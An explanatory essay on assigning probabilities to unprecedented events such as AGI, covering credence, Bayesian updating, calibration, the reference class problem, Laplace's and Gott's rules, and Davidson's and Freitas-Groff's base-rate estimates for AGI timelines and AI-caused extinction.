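# Assigning probabilities to unprecedented technological events: choosing a reference class and a model

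## What does a probability mean for an event that has never happened?

Forecasters often put probabilities on technological events that have no precedent. The best-known case is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) defines as AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human at no greater cost. By most accounts nobody has built such a system yet, and researchers disagree about how one would come about. A typical forecasting question is whether AGI will exist by the end of 2035.

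Forecasters can answer many questions about the future from records of past cases. Angelina Jolie's doctors, for example, told her that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, and Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, presumes that the number came from data on women with the same genetic mutation. No such record exists for AGI. About seventy years of research have produced no success, so anyone who took the probability directly from past attempts would get zero for 2035 and every later year. The same method would have ruled out the aeroplane in 1902.

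### Frequency and credence

On one view, a probability is a frequency. The forecaster picks a reference class, which is a set of past cases similar to the event, and calculates the share in which the outcome occurred, called the base rate. Jolie's 87% then means that about 87 of every 100 women in the class developed the disease.

Defining probability as frequency works badly when cases are few. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the example of a coin tossed exactly once, where the frequency of heads is either 0 or 1 even if the coin is fair. Philosophers call this the problem of the single case, and it is worse for events that nobody could repeat, such as the 2020 US presidential election. Richard von Mises, a leading frequency theorist, accepted this consequence and wrote that the phrase "probability of death" "has no meaning at all for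 us" when it refers to one person. By that standard, the probability of AGI by 2035 has no meaning either. But von Mises defined probability over infinite sequences of trials, and as the encyclopedia entry points out, that would make every probability statement about the real world meaningless, including those insurers rely on.

The other interpretation treats a probability as a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Someone with a credence of 0.2 in AGI by 2035 is as confident that it will arrive by then as they would be of drawing the only red ball at random from a bag of five. A credence doesn't require the event to be repeatable, so someone can have one about a one-off event.

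Credences still have to obey the rules of probability. If the credence in AGI by 2035 is 0.2, the credence in no AGI by then must be 0.8, and the credence in AGI by 2040 cannot be lower than 0.2, because if AGI arrives by 2035, it has also arrived by 2040. The philosopher James M. Joyce gave a reason for this in 1998. If someone's credences break the rules, there is another set of credences that obeys them and is closer to the truth however the world turns out.

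The rules don't determine what credence to start with. One person can have a credence of 0.01 in AGI by 2035 and another 0.9, and both can be consistent. Strict subjectivists think rationality requires little beyond following these rules. At the other extreme, some philosophers hold that a given body of evidence permits exactly one credence. The dispute hardly matters for a coin, because a few hundred tosses will bring everyone to similar credences, but there are no such repeated trials for AGI.

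Höltgen argues that the two understandings are closer than they look, because every probability comes from a prediction method. Someone chooses which features of the situation to consider and feeds them into a model, which may be as simple as a look-up table. Even the usual roulette odds come from a model, which assumes a fair wheel and leaves out the ball's motion. In the 1960s Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that did better than those odds, and used it in casinos. Depending on a model therefore doesn't in itself discredit a credence about AGI. The main concern is whether any available method deserves trust. When none does, Höltgen calls the situation Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight.

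### Priors and updating

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good called the probabilities of "events that have never occurred" a main difficulty in understanding how memory retrieves facts. He held that every practical inference should combine an initial probability with the weight of the evidence. The initial probability, or prior, is a person's credence before taking a given piece of evidence into account. Updating means moving from the prior to a new credence.

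Suppose a forecaster's prior for AGI by 2035 is 0.2, and that in 2027 an AI system passes a hard new test of office work. She thinks a pass by that date had a 60% chance if the world is on course for AGI by 2035, and a 30% chance if it is not. Now picture 100 equally likely worlds. Twenty are on course, and 12 of those see the pass. Eighty are not on course, and 24 of those see it too. That makes 36 worlds with a pass, of which 12 lead to AGI, so her new credence is 12/36, or one third. In symbols:

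P(AGI | pass) = (0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.12 / 0.36 ≈ 0.33

If the system had failed, the same calculation would have given her a probability of 8/64, or 0.125. A colleague who started at 0.5 and agreed with her about the test would reach two thirds after the pass. The pass doubles the odds for both of them (from 1:4 to 1:2 for her and from 1:1 to 2:1 for him), so his odds are still four times hers.

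For an unprecedented event, the 60% and the 30% are also judgements, because nobody has observed many worlds approaching AGI and counted the passes. Updating keeps a forecaster consistent, but it doesn't provide these numbers.

Bayes' rule also cannot change a prior of exactly zero, since zero times anything is zero. According to a Gizmodo article, Good therefore gave the existence of God a small positive probability, so that he could learn from new data if any turned up. Reading the table of failed attempts at AGI literally would set the probability of AGI at zero, and no later success in the laboratory could raise it.

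### Calibration, and why one outcome settles little

If a credence is only somebody's degree of belief, it may seem that nobody can check it. Forecasters do have a check, called calibration: of the events to which a forecaster gives 60%, about 60% should occur. Höltgen's definition is more general. Write p for each forecast, and y for each outcome, with y = 1 if the event occurred and y = 0 if it did not. The forecasts are calibrated on a set of d events when

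p₁ + p₂ + … + p_d = y₁ + y₂ + … + y_d

Forecasts of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 add up to 2, so they are calibrated if two of the three events happen. But calibrated forecasts can still be unhelpful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose a day for a picnic.

The check needs many events. Suppose a forecaster's probabilities are too high by 0.2 on average over a large population of questions. By Höltgen's calculation, fewer than 0.4% of possible samples of 500 questions would make that error look smaller than 0.05, so 500 forecasts are almost always enough to reveal it. For a sample of one, the same formula gives an upper limit of about 99%, so it gives almost no assurance that one forecast would reveal the error.

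A single outcome is therefore very weak evidence of how good a single forecast was, and it can prove the forecast wrong only if the forecast was exactly 0 or 1. Suppose one person gave an event a probability of 0.6, another gave it 0.4, and it happened. The Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, is 0.16 for the first person and 0.36 for the second, where lower is better. But statisticians designed such scores for people who forecast repeatedly, and a lucky guess of 0.6 would also have scored 0.16.

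Good wrote that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build a machine far beyond human intelligence within the twentieth century. Nobody did. Good's phrase fits a credence of 0.55, which would make the failure about as surprising as a coin landing tails, but it also fits 0.95, which would make the failure count heavily against the forecast. A newer example comes from the forecasting site Metaculus, where the public predicts when someone will announce a "weakly general" AI, a lower bar than AGI. In 2023, The Decoder reported that the median forecast was January 2026. That month passed and the question stayed open. This doesn't refute the forecasters, because the median is the date by which they saw an even chance of the announcement.

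People can examine the method behind a probability and that method's record on other questions. Höltgen argues that good calibration in the past gives at least some reason to trust a method's next forecast, provided the new question resembles the old ones. That condition is hard to meet for AGI, because a forecaster's record on elections and interest rates consists of events that have happened in some form before.

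### Two events and their definitions

Besides AGI, the other recurring event in these forecasts is an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid, self-sustaining growth in AI capability that comes from AI doing AI research. The idea comes from Good, who defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Good reasoned that, since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

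Good called an intelligence explosion unquestionable, which is too strong. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) spells out a step that Good left implicit, that each system builds the next and each has to be better than the last at AI research as well as at other things. Ord allows that this loop might only speed up progress by some multiple, or that its gains might quickly fizzle out. AGI could therefore arrive without an explosion following it, so a forecaster needs a separate credence for each event. In 2026 the median Metaculus forecast for the time between a weakly general AI and the first superintelligent one was 28 months.

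Changing the definition of either event changes the question. Metaculus has two questions about general AI. For the weaker standard, as The Decoder describes it, a single system must manage tasks that a typical college graduate finds easy, such as the mathematics part of the SAT (a US college entrance exam), and must explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The stricter standard includes a two-hour Turing test in which human judges actively try to catch the machine out, according to the copy of the rules in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*. When Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), the weaker of the two questions, had a median of October 2027 in late 2025, the median for the stricter one was June 2033. By the 2026 snapshot the two medians were September 2027 and November 2030. The gap had shrunk from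 more than five and a half years to a little over three, but a headline about "when AGI will arrive" could still have used either date. (Expert surveys are just as sensitive to wording.)

AI companies do not share a definition of AGI either. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Taken literally, that includes plumbing and nursing, which Davidson's "cognitive task" leaves out, and it sets no condition on cost. Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese article on the lack of consensus, contrasts OpenAI's economic test with the researcher François Chollet's emphasis on learning efficiency, Google DeepMind's profile of cognitive abilities, and Anthropic's emphasis on the acceleration of research.

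By late 2026, whether AGI had arrived depended on how it was defined. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that September, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath but 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test closer to real office work (吴, *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI "I do think we're there", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that it had arrived. However, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) notes that neither named a definition or a test.

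A score of 41.4% on office work is hard to reconcile with "virtually any cognitive task", so by Davidson's definition the event has not yet happened. Whether a system "can do" a task also depends on the success rate required. According to Huxiu's figures, Astra can work alone for 12 hours if a 50% success rate is enough, but for only 70 minutes if the user needs 80%.

### Similar cases, models and inputs

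Once the definition is fixed, three things can still be unknown. An everyday forecast shows how they differ. The forecast is whether a woman will finish her first marathon within four hours and ten minutes, which is also an event that has never happened for her.

She could look at similar cases. Suppose eight in ten first-timers from her running club beat that time, but only three in ten first-timers in the whole city did. She belongs to both groups, and she can't tell from the figures which one to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

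Or she could build a model from her half-marathon time of two hours. If she holds the same pace throughout, she finishes in 4:00 and makes it. If she takes a quarter longer over each kilometre after the first 30, as tired runners may, she finishes in about 4:17 and does not. Uncertainty about which model or equation describes the process, in this case whether she holds her pace or slows down, is called structural uncertainty.

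Her half-marathon time is an uncertain measure of her ability. The course may have been short or the day hot, so her true level could be anywhere between 1:55 and 2:05. That range gives a marathon finish between 3:50 and 4:10 on the steady-pace model, and between about 4:07 and 4:28 on the slowing model. This is parameter uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the numbers that go into a given model. She can reduce it by running another half-marathon, but she still won't know whether she slows down after 30 kilometres.

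Höltgen's account of prediction methods also separates the choice of features from the choice of predictor. The features a forecaster attends to determine which other cases count as similar. Two forecasters who agree on the features can still get different answers if they use different predictors. For example, a man's chance of living to 61, given his age, nationality and illness, depends on whose mortality table the forecaster uses.

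Forecasts of an intelligence explosion contain the same split between model and inputs. In a common model that Ord examines, the capability of AI, A, improves at a speed that depends on its current level:

dA/dt = k × Aⁿ

With n = 1, capability grows exponentially. If n is even slightly above 1, capability reaches infinity at a definite date (a finite-time singularity), so the model must fail by then. Doubt about n is parameter uncertainty, but the form of the equation is also an assumption. Ord shows that if A × log(A) replaces Aⁿ, growth outruns every exponential but never reaches infinity. No value of n produces that behaviour, so a forecaster won't find it by trying every plausible n.

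## Why does the choice of reference class change the answer?

The marathon runner's two figures, 80% from her club and 30% from her city, both came from correct counts, so she can't choose between them by counting more carefully.

The English logician John Venn described this problem in 1866. Every person or event has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes, and an outcome can be common in one class and rare in another. In Venn's made-up example, nine in ten Englishmen who move to Madeira get worse, but nine in ten people with tuberculosis who move there get better. Both statistics can be true, so the doctor of John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis, can put the chance that Madeira will help him at 10% or at 90%, depending on which class the doctor uses.

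### The narrowest class

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach thought nobody could avoid choosing a class. In *Probability and Induction*, a chapter of a 1938 book, he considered a doctor who calls a patient's death from tuberculosis highly probable. The patient's friends want to know about this one man, but the doctor's statement can only refer to how often similar patients die. Reichenbach applied the same reasoning to one-off events. He judged it probable that Napoleon fell ill during the battle of Leipzig because the kind of chronicles that report the illness have usually proved right when checked, so his class consisted of reports rather than battles. Similarly, a forecaster could class a prediction of AGI with other predictions from the same sort of expert.

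Reichenbach also proposed using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. By this rule, Smith's doctor should look for records of Englishmen with tuberculosis who moved to Madeira. If there are 500 of them and 350 improved, Smith's probability of improving is 70%, and the doctor can ignore the figures for the two broader classes. The rule makes sense because a narrower class uses more of what the doctor knows about Smith.

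But a narrower class also contains fewer cases. Suppose the doctor has only 20 such records, and 12 of those patients improved. The frequency is 60%, but with so few cases the long-run rate could easily be anywhere between 40% and 80%. If the doctor adds Smith's age and occupation, perhaps one record remains, and the frequency has to be 0% or 100%. Reichenbach's rule doesn't set how many records are enough, so two doctors can both follow it and stop at different classes. Reichenbach accepted that there is no formal solution when two classes give different frequencies and nobody has data on their overlap. The doctor can then only collect more cases.

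The narrowest class that contains the first AGI has one member, which hasn't arrived yet, so forecasters can't use that class to estimate a probability. They have to use a broader one, and there are many ways to broaden it. Davidson's candidates, for example, range from high-impact technologies to famous mathematical conjectures. Neither of those classes contains the other, so forecasters can't choose between them by picking the narrower one.

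### Does every kind of probability have this problem?

In 2007 Alan Hájek argued that the reference class problem, long treated as an objection to defining probability as frequency, affects every interpretation of probability. The oldest interpretation defines probability as the share of equally possible cases in which the event occurs, so the answer depends on how we divide the possibilities into cases. If the cases are "AGI by 2035" and "no AGI by 2035", the probability of AGI by 2035 is 1/2. Splitting the first case into AGI from larger models and AGI from a new kind of design raises it to 2/3. Another interpretation treats probability as the physical tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome. But one laboratory fits many descriptions, such as "well-funded laboratory" or "laboratory that builds language models", and set-ups of those kinds may have different tendencies.

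Hájek argued that strict subjectivism avoids the reference class problem only by giving no guidance, since it lets a person adopt any consistent credences without choosing a class. A subjectivist who adds that credences should follow known frequencies must again decide which frequencies to use.

Hájek concluded that conditional probabilities are the basic kind. On this view there is no unconditional probability that John Smith will recover, only a probability given that he is an Englishman, another given that he has tuberculosis, and so on. This answers the metaphysical question of why an event seems to have several probabilities at once, but the doctor still has the practical problem of choosing which one to act on.

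Höltgen goes further and writes that the reference class problem is "not actually a problem". If every probability is the output of a prediction method, changing the class changes the method, so there is no reason to expect the same number. This dependence on the class is not a defect, because no probability exists independently of a class. Höltgen recommends choosing a method that can be expected to be calibrated on the events one cares about. A life insurer needs its predictions to add up correctly over all its English customers, while a chest hospital needs this over its patients, so the two could give Smith different probabilities without either making a mistake.

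This advice suits an insurer, which makes thousands of predictions. If two mortality tables disagree about 5,000 customers, the insurer can wait, count the deaths, and correct whichever table did worse. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that making many predictions at once reduces the reference class problem, but grants that statistical tools cannot solve it for one individual.

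AGI is like that one individual. Höltgen concedes that we can't expect calibration from someone who makes only a few predictions about grave events, and suggests more caution in such cases, which a forecaster can express by giving ranges. A set of ranges counts as calibrated if the number of events that occur lies between the sum of the lower limits and the sum of the upper limits. Ten forecasts of "10% to 30%" therefore pass if one, two or three of the ten events happen, but forecasts of "0 to 100%" always pass.

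A good record on other questions doesn't settle the choice either, because we would still have to decide whether AGI resembles those questions, which is the reference class problem again. Höltgen's reply usefully removes the need to find one correct class, but its replacement criterion requires outcomes to check against, and there are none for AGI.

### Where past cases work well

Forecasters use reference classes because they often give more accurate predictions than reasoning from the details of a single case. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people planning a project tend to take the inside view, imagining its steps and adding up the time. They advised planners to start with the outside view, which means looking at how similar projects had turned out.

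Kahneman saw the difference himself in the 1970s, when he joined a team in Israel that was writing a school textbook on decision-making. The team expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked a colleague, an expert on school curricula, how other such teams had fared. The colleague recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had all taken at least seven years. He had known this when he made his own optimistic estimate, but hadn't thought to use it. The book took eight years. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), a collection of base rates for AI disasters, quotes Kahneman and Dan Lovallo's 1993 conclusion that, when both views are applied with equal skill, the outside view is "much more likely to yield a realistic estimate".

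Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned this advice into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster collects the estimated and final costs of finished projects of the same type and works out how the overruns are distributed. The forecaster then raises the new project's estimate enough to give it a chosen chance of staying within budget. In guidance he co-wrote for the British government in 2004, a rail project needed an extra 40% for an even chance and 57% for an 80% chance.

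A planned tram line in Edinburgh was the first project to have its forecast adjusted this way. Its promoters forecast a cost of £320 million, including £64 million for contingencies. The consultants Ove Arup added 57% to the remaining £256 million, which gave a total of about £400 million. The trams started running in 2014, three years late and on a shortened route, at a cost of £776 million, or about £628 million in 2004 prices. In those prices, the adjustment covered only about a quarter of the gap between the promoters' forecast and the final cost.

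That is one project, and about one in five should exceed a limit set at 80%. But the choice of class still affected the estimate. The consultants warned that £400 million was probably too low, because the 57% came from projects whose sponsors were ready to build, and the Edinburgh line was at an earlier and riskier stage. Trams also run along streets, and if the consultants had classed the line as a road project, they would have added 32% under the guidance, for a total of about £340 million.

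Still, these disagreements are small. Any sensible class of transport projects would have led Edinburgh to expect an overrun, because the records cover many completed projects and show a consistent pattern.

### The dispute over AI

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog about how to classify AI. Hanson compared it with the arrival of farming and of industry. Each of those made the world economy grow much faster and spread across many societies, so Hanson expected AI to speed up growth without any single project overtaking everyone else. Yudkowsky thought the comparison failed because farmers and factory owners had the same kind of brain as their ancestors, but an AI could redesign its own mind. He thought a closer parallel was the evolution of human intelligence, which put one species far ahead of all the others.

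Arguments over reference classes can go on indefinitely, and people who have them call this "reference class tennis". One side puts superhuman AI in a class with prophecies of a new world, which have a long record of failure. The other side puts it with flying machines and travel to the Moon, which many experts also dismissed. AI has enough features to fit either class, so each side can always find another argument.

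Yudkowsky proposed a test to settle disputes over reference classes. A forecaster may use a class only if the new case differs from the past cases no more than they differ from one another. For example, someone who has finished their Christmas shopping on 23 December ten years in a row can safely predict the same date for the eleventh. If the new case fails this test, Yudkowsky calls the exercise an analogy. An analogy may still be useful, but the outside view's good record on shopping and building projects doesn't show that the analogy is reliable.

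The Edinburgh line more or less passes this test. Hanson's class is harder to judge, partly because it has only two past members. If the speed of the change matters, AI may still fit the class, since farming took thousands of years to spread and industry took a few centuries. If it matters what does the thinking, AI differs from both, because humans did the thinking in each. A forecaster therefore has to decide which features count before applying the test. Höltgen cites the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who suspected that people's habits of prediction determine what they find similar, rather than the reverse.

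Even the shopper has to judge whether this year is like past years, since a baby might arrive. A forecast about AI takes much more of the same kind of judgement. Yudkowsky's test is good at exposing a reference class of five hand-picked events that all ended the same way, but it won't settle a dispute between people who disagree about what makes AI distinctive.

In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo proposes dropping the term "outside view" altogether. He begins with someone's remark that people can only study AGI take-off with the outside view, since nobody has ever seen one. Kokotajlo calls this exactly backwards, because the outside view would need past take-offs. He then lists the things he remembers people calling "the outside view" in hundreds of conversations. Besides reference classes, they included extending a trend, trusting a crowd of experts, averaging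 several methods, and doubting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. People had applied both "outside view" and "inside view" to one well-known model of AI timelines, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra.

Kokotajlo guessed that only about a fifth of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class, and he complained that the rest benefited from the reputation of reference-class forecasting. Someone who says that AGI is unlikely "on the outside view" may have a dataset, as Davidson does, or may just find the idea weird, and the phrase makes both reasons sound equally respectable. Kokotajlo didn't object to most of the methods themselves, but he wanted people to name the one they were using so that others could ask which reference class they had chosen and why.

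Critics of the essay thought a permanent ban went too far. One defended the old terms as useful for distinguishing between arguments based on patterns and arguments based on mechanisms. Kokotajlo called a milder version of his proposal sensible but stood by the original. Yudkowsky expected the ban to fail because people would relabel whatever they were doing as "reference class forecasting". The most useful part of the proposal seems to be asking people to name their reference class and its members, which works whatever terms they use.

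### From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6

Freitas-Groff collected dozens of reference classes for a single event, the extinction of humanity by 2070 because of superhuman AGI. The probability ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on the class and how one interprets it. These numbers are meant as priors. They come from tables for the first fifty years after superhuman AI appears, so they don't account for the chance that it arrives late or never.

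The low end comes from a class of other things that might kill everyone, such as asteroids, exploding stars and engineered diseases. Bioterrorism has the highest figure, based on a curve fitted to past attacks. The curve gives a chance of eight billion deaths of about 1.1 in 100,000 per year, or 0.056% (1 in 1,800) over fifty years. The risks from space are much smaller and lower the weighted average for the class to about 1 in 19,000. The headline figure of 1 in 10,000 is between that average and the bioterrorism figure.

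Freitas-Groff had two reasons for using this class. First, the case for extinction by AI rests on argument, and an educated reader new to the arguments about asteroids or supervolcanoes might find them about as convincing. Second, human extinction is hard to bring about by any route, since almost everyone has to die at around the same time. However, unlike an asteroid, an AI with its own goals might seek out survivors, so Freitas-Groff thinks the class probably gives too low an estimate.

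The high end of the range comes from a reference class of newly intelligent species and what happened to the animals around them. After humans spread across the world, 67% of the genera (groups of closely related species) of large land animals died out, as did 50% of the species. Taken at face value, that would make human extinction more likely than not. But Freitas-Groff points out that chimpanzees and gorillas are also intelligent and, as far as he knows, have not driven any species extinct. If they belong in the class, the human figure should be averaged with their zeros.

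| Which animals count as newly intelligent | Share of large-animal genera lost, per genus in the class | Share of large-animal species lost, per species in the class |
|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 67% | 50% |
| Great apes (4 genera, 8 species) | 16.8% | 6.3% |
| Primates (72 genera, 450 species) | 0.9% | 0.1% |

Every number in the table is based on the same wave of extinctions. The highest is about 600 times the lowest, and the difference comes entirely from what the class includes and whether one counts genera or species. Freitas-Groff doesn't specify which calculation produced the headline figure of 1 in 6, but the figure for great-ape genera, 16.8%, matches it almost exactly.

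The table also depends on an assumption about speed, because humans took tens of thousands of years to do this damage and the question covers only fifty. If a superhuman AI works at the pace of a biological species, Freitas-Groff sets the fifty-year figure for these rows at zero. If its pace depends on how much computation it performs, it could match the whole human record within fifty years, and the table's figures are unchanged. He gives the two assumptions equal weight.

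The 67% is also weak because it rests on only one example of the kind of new arrival AGI is supposed to resemble, which is humans. It looks like a frequency from a large sample because many kinds of animal died out. By Yudkowsky's standard the comparison is an analogy, though it may still be the most relevant one available.

Estimates from other classes fall between these two or span the whole range. Past inventions that might have seemed threatening at the time give between 0.6% and 6%, even though none of them caused extinction. Product defects give estimates from 58.5%, the share of car models that manufacturers recall within fifty years, down to 1 in 5 billion, the estimated chance of death from contaminated meat. Freitas-Groff finds the product-defect class uninformative and gives it little weight, which seems reasonable.

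Freitas-Groff accepts that there is a lot of room for reference class tennis, but still thinks the exercise constrains the answer. Probabilities in the single digits or low double digits fit many of the classes. To get well above that, a forecaster has to rely almost entirely on what humans did to large animals and leave out the other apes. This seems right, and the best use of such a collection is probably to show forecasters, such as someone who gives a 60% chance of extinction, which comparison they are relying on. Some critics go further and conclude that no suitable class exists and that governments should set such numbers aside.

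Narrowing the class, as Reichenbach advised, also changes the answer in the animal case. In the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, between 62% and 80% of the large animals died out. In Africa and Eurasia, where animals had lived alongside humans or their ancestors for much longer, between 11% and 26% did. Both narrower classes have reasonable statistics, but the first gives a risk several times higher than the second. To choose between them, a forecaster needs a view on how suddenly AGI would arrive, which has to come from the details of how people are building it.

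## What can be inferred from past technologies and from the failure to build AGI so far?

Freitas-Groff's reference classes concern what AGI might do once it exists. Forecasters also use reference classes to estimate when it will arrive, and for that question they can also use the record of failed attempts to build it. Taking the success rate in that record as the probability of success would give zero. More than two centuries ago, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to get a usable probability from such a record.

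### Laplace's rule of succession

Laplace asked how confident people should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if they know only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the chance of a sunrise is unknown but the same every day, and that before the first day every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The same reasoning applies to AGI if each year of research is treated as a trial, meaning one unit of effort that might have produced AGI.

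The rule can be derived by imagining balls rolled along a table one metre long. Someone rolls the first ball, which is equally likely to stop anywhere along the table, and marks where it stops. The mark's distance from the left end, in metres, represents the unknown chance of success. She then rolls one more ball for each year of research, counting it as a success if it stops to the left of the mark and a failure if it stops to the right.

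After 64 failures there are 65 points on the table (the mark and 64 balls), and the mark is furthest to the left. The points divide the table into 66 gaps. The next ball is equally likely to land in any gap, because all the balls roll in the same way and no ordering is more likely than another. It succeeds only if it lands to the left of the mark, so the chance of success is 1 in 66. After n failures, it is 1/(n + 2).

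For a forecast over several years, we multiply the chances of failing in each. The chance of m more failures in a row is

(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + m)/(n + m + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

because every other term cancels. The chance of at least one success is therefore m/(n + m + 1).

Davidson applied this rule to AGI in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He counted from 1956, when the Dartmouth College workshop took place, which historians usually treat as the start of AI research. With 64 failed years by the end of 2020, the rule gives a probability of 16/81, or about 20%, that AGI will be developed in the 16 years to the end of 2036.

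Davidson didn't believe this number. If the people at Dartmouth had used the rule in 1956, with no failures yet to count, they would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving within a year and a 91% (10/11) chance of arriving within ten. Ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed in their first year, as everyone knew in 1956. Davidson argues that this early optimism carries over into the rule's later forecasts. Under Laplace's rule, the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year is that it hasn't arrived yet, but a sensible person would have doubted it before research began.

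The rule's early forecasts also change with the unit of time, even if the facts about AI research stay the same. If a trial is a year, the chance of success in the first ten years is 10/11, or 91%. If a trial is a month, it rises to 120/121, or 99%, and if a trial is two years, it falls to 5/6, or 83%. This happens because the rule gives the first trial a 50% chance of success, however short the trial is.

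By 2020, though, the choice of unit made almost no difference. Counting in months gives 192/961 for AGI by 2036, which is still 20%. So the trouble with units is a good reason to distrust the rule, but it doesn't show that 20% is too high, the way the argument about early optimism does.

### A lower starting point

Davidson's remedy was to let the forecaster choose the first-trial probability, which is the chance that the first trial succeeds, as judged before any effort begins. He writes it as 1/N, and in Laplace's rule N is 2.

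One way to picture this is with imaginary observations. Laplace's rule gives the same answers as simply counting successes would if the forecaster had already seen one success and one failure before the start. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the forecaster starts with one imaginary success and 299 imaginary failures. After n real failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(N + n). Multiplying the chances of failure as before gives the chance of success within the next m trials:

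P = m / (N − 1 + n + m)

With N = 300, n = 64 and m = 16, this is 16/379, or 4.2%. The table compares four values of N. The third column leaves out the 64 years of failure, so the difference between the last two columns is the effect of including them.

| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in the first 100 years, judged in 1956 | Chance in any 16 years, ignoring the failures so far | Chance by 2036, after 64 failures |
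|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 99% | 94% | 20% |
| 1/100 | 50% | 14% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 25% | 5.1% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% |

The failure to build AGI is strong evidence against the view that it would be easy, but 64 years without success barely changes the estimate of someone who always expected it to take centuries. The record therefore rules out high probabilities, since no choice of N in this formula gives more than 20% for 2036. But a forecaster who gives 1% can't justify it by pointing to decades of failure, because nearly all of the pessimism has to come from their initial assumptions. Davidson draws the same conclusion about any estimate below roughly 5%.

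(Readers may come across a different starting point. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a popular guide to the framework, gives Davidson's preferred first-trial probability as 4%. That is a slip. His figure was 1/300, and 4% is the chance of AGI by 2036 that follows from it. A first-trial probability of 4% would give about 15%.)

One of the framework's two further settings is the number of imaginary successes, v, which controls how fast the estimate falls as failures accumulate. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(N + n/v). If the estimate starts at 1/100, 50 failures lower it to 1/150 with v = 1, to 1/105 with v = 10, and to 1/600 with v = 0.1. Davidson thought the 1/105 and 1/600 results were unreasonable and preferred values of v between 0.5 and 1. For N = 300, the choice within that range makes little difference, since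 the probability of AGI by 2036 is 3.6% with v = 0.5 and 4.2% with v = 1.

The other setting is the starting date. Moving it to 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable, raises the estimate from 4.2% to 4.8%. Moving it to 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since the dawn of civilisation, lowers the estimate to 0.22% if every year counts as a full trial. A Bronze Age year shouldn't count as a full trial, because it brought far less technical progress than a year in the 1990s. Davidson tried weighting the years by world population, by economic growth and by the growth of French income per person. With these weightings, the nearly 7,000 years before 1956 count as between 139 and 220 modern years, and the estimate is around 3%.

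### Gott's rule

In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule that needs even less information. He called it Copernican, after the astronomer who denied that the Earth has a special place in the universe. The rule assumes that we don't observe things at a special time either, so the present is equally likely to fall at any point in a thing's total lifetime.

Gott had used this reasoning when he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, eight years after it was built. If his visit fell at a random point in the Wall's life, there was a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half, in which case the Wall would last between about three and 24 more years. The Wall came down 20 years later.

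For AGI, the thing with a lifetime is the period of unsuccessful search. After n years, the search will end within m more years if its total length turns out to be less than n + m. In that case the share of its life already over is more than n/(n + m). Since every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the chance of this is

P = m / (n + m)

Gott's rule is Davidson's formula with N = 1. For AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020, it gives 16/80, or 20%, which is almost the same as the result from Laplace's rule. The results are close because Laplace's rule becomes Gott's rule as the trials become very short.

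Taken literally, N = 1 means that the first attempt is certain to succeed. Anyone who believed this about AGI in 1956 could not have kept believing it through 1957. The rule gives an answer only after some time has passed, and its early answers are poor. After one year of failed AI research, it would have given a 50% chance of success in the following year. Davidson gives the example of a building that has stood for a month. Gott's reasoning implies a 50% chance that it will come down within another month, although we know that most buildings last for decades.

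Gott's rule becomes reasonable once something has gone on for much longer than anyone expected, because the real failures then far outnumber the imaginary ones. With N = 300, that would take thousands of years of failed AI research. After 64 years, the answer still depends mostly on the choice of N.

### Four classes for one number

Davidson returned to reference classes to choose N. For each class, he asked what first-trial probability would be sensible for a typical member, then used the answer as a limit or a rough estimate for AGI.

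The class Davidson trusted most consists of ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific or engineering field is trying to build. He listed 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. With one imaginary success, the median waiting time is N − 1 trials, so using the 75 years unadjusted would give N = 76 and a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. But the list leaves out fields that failed or haven't finished, and including them would make the typical wait longer. Davidson tried to allow for them by using a conservative estimate of 1/300, which corresponds to a 25% chance of success within a century. His optimistic estimate was 1/50. He also set a lower limit of 1/3000, because he thought a serious field with a feasible goal should be given at least a 3% chance of reaching it in a hundred years.

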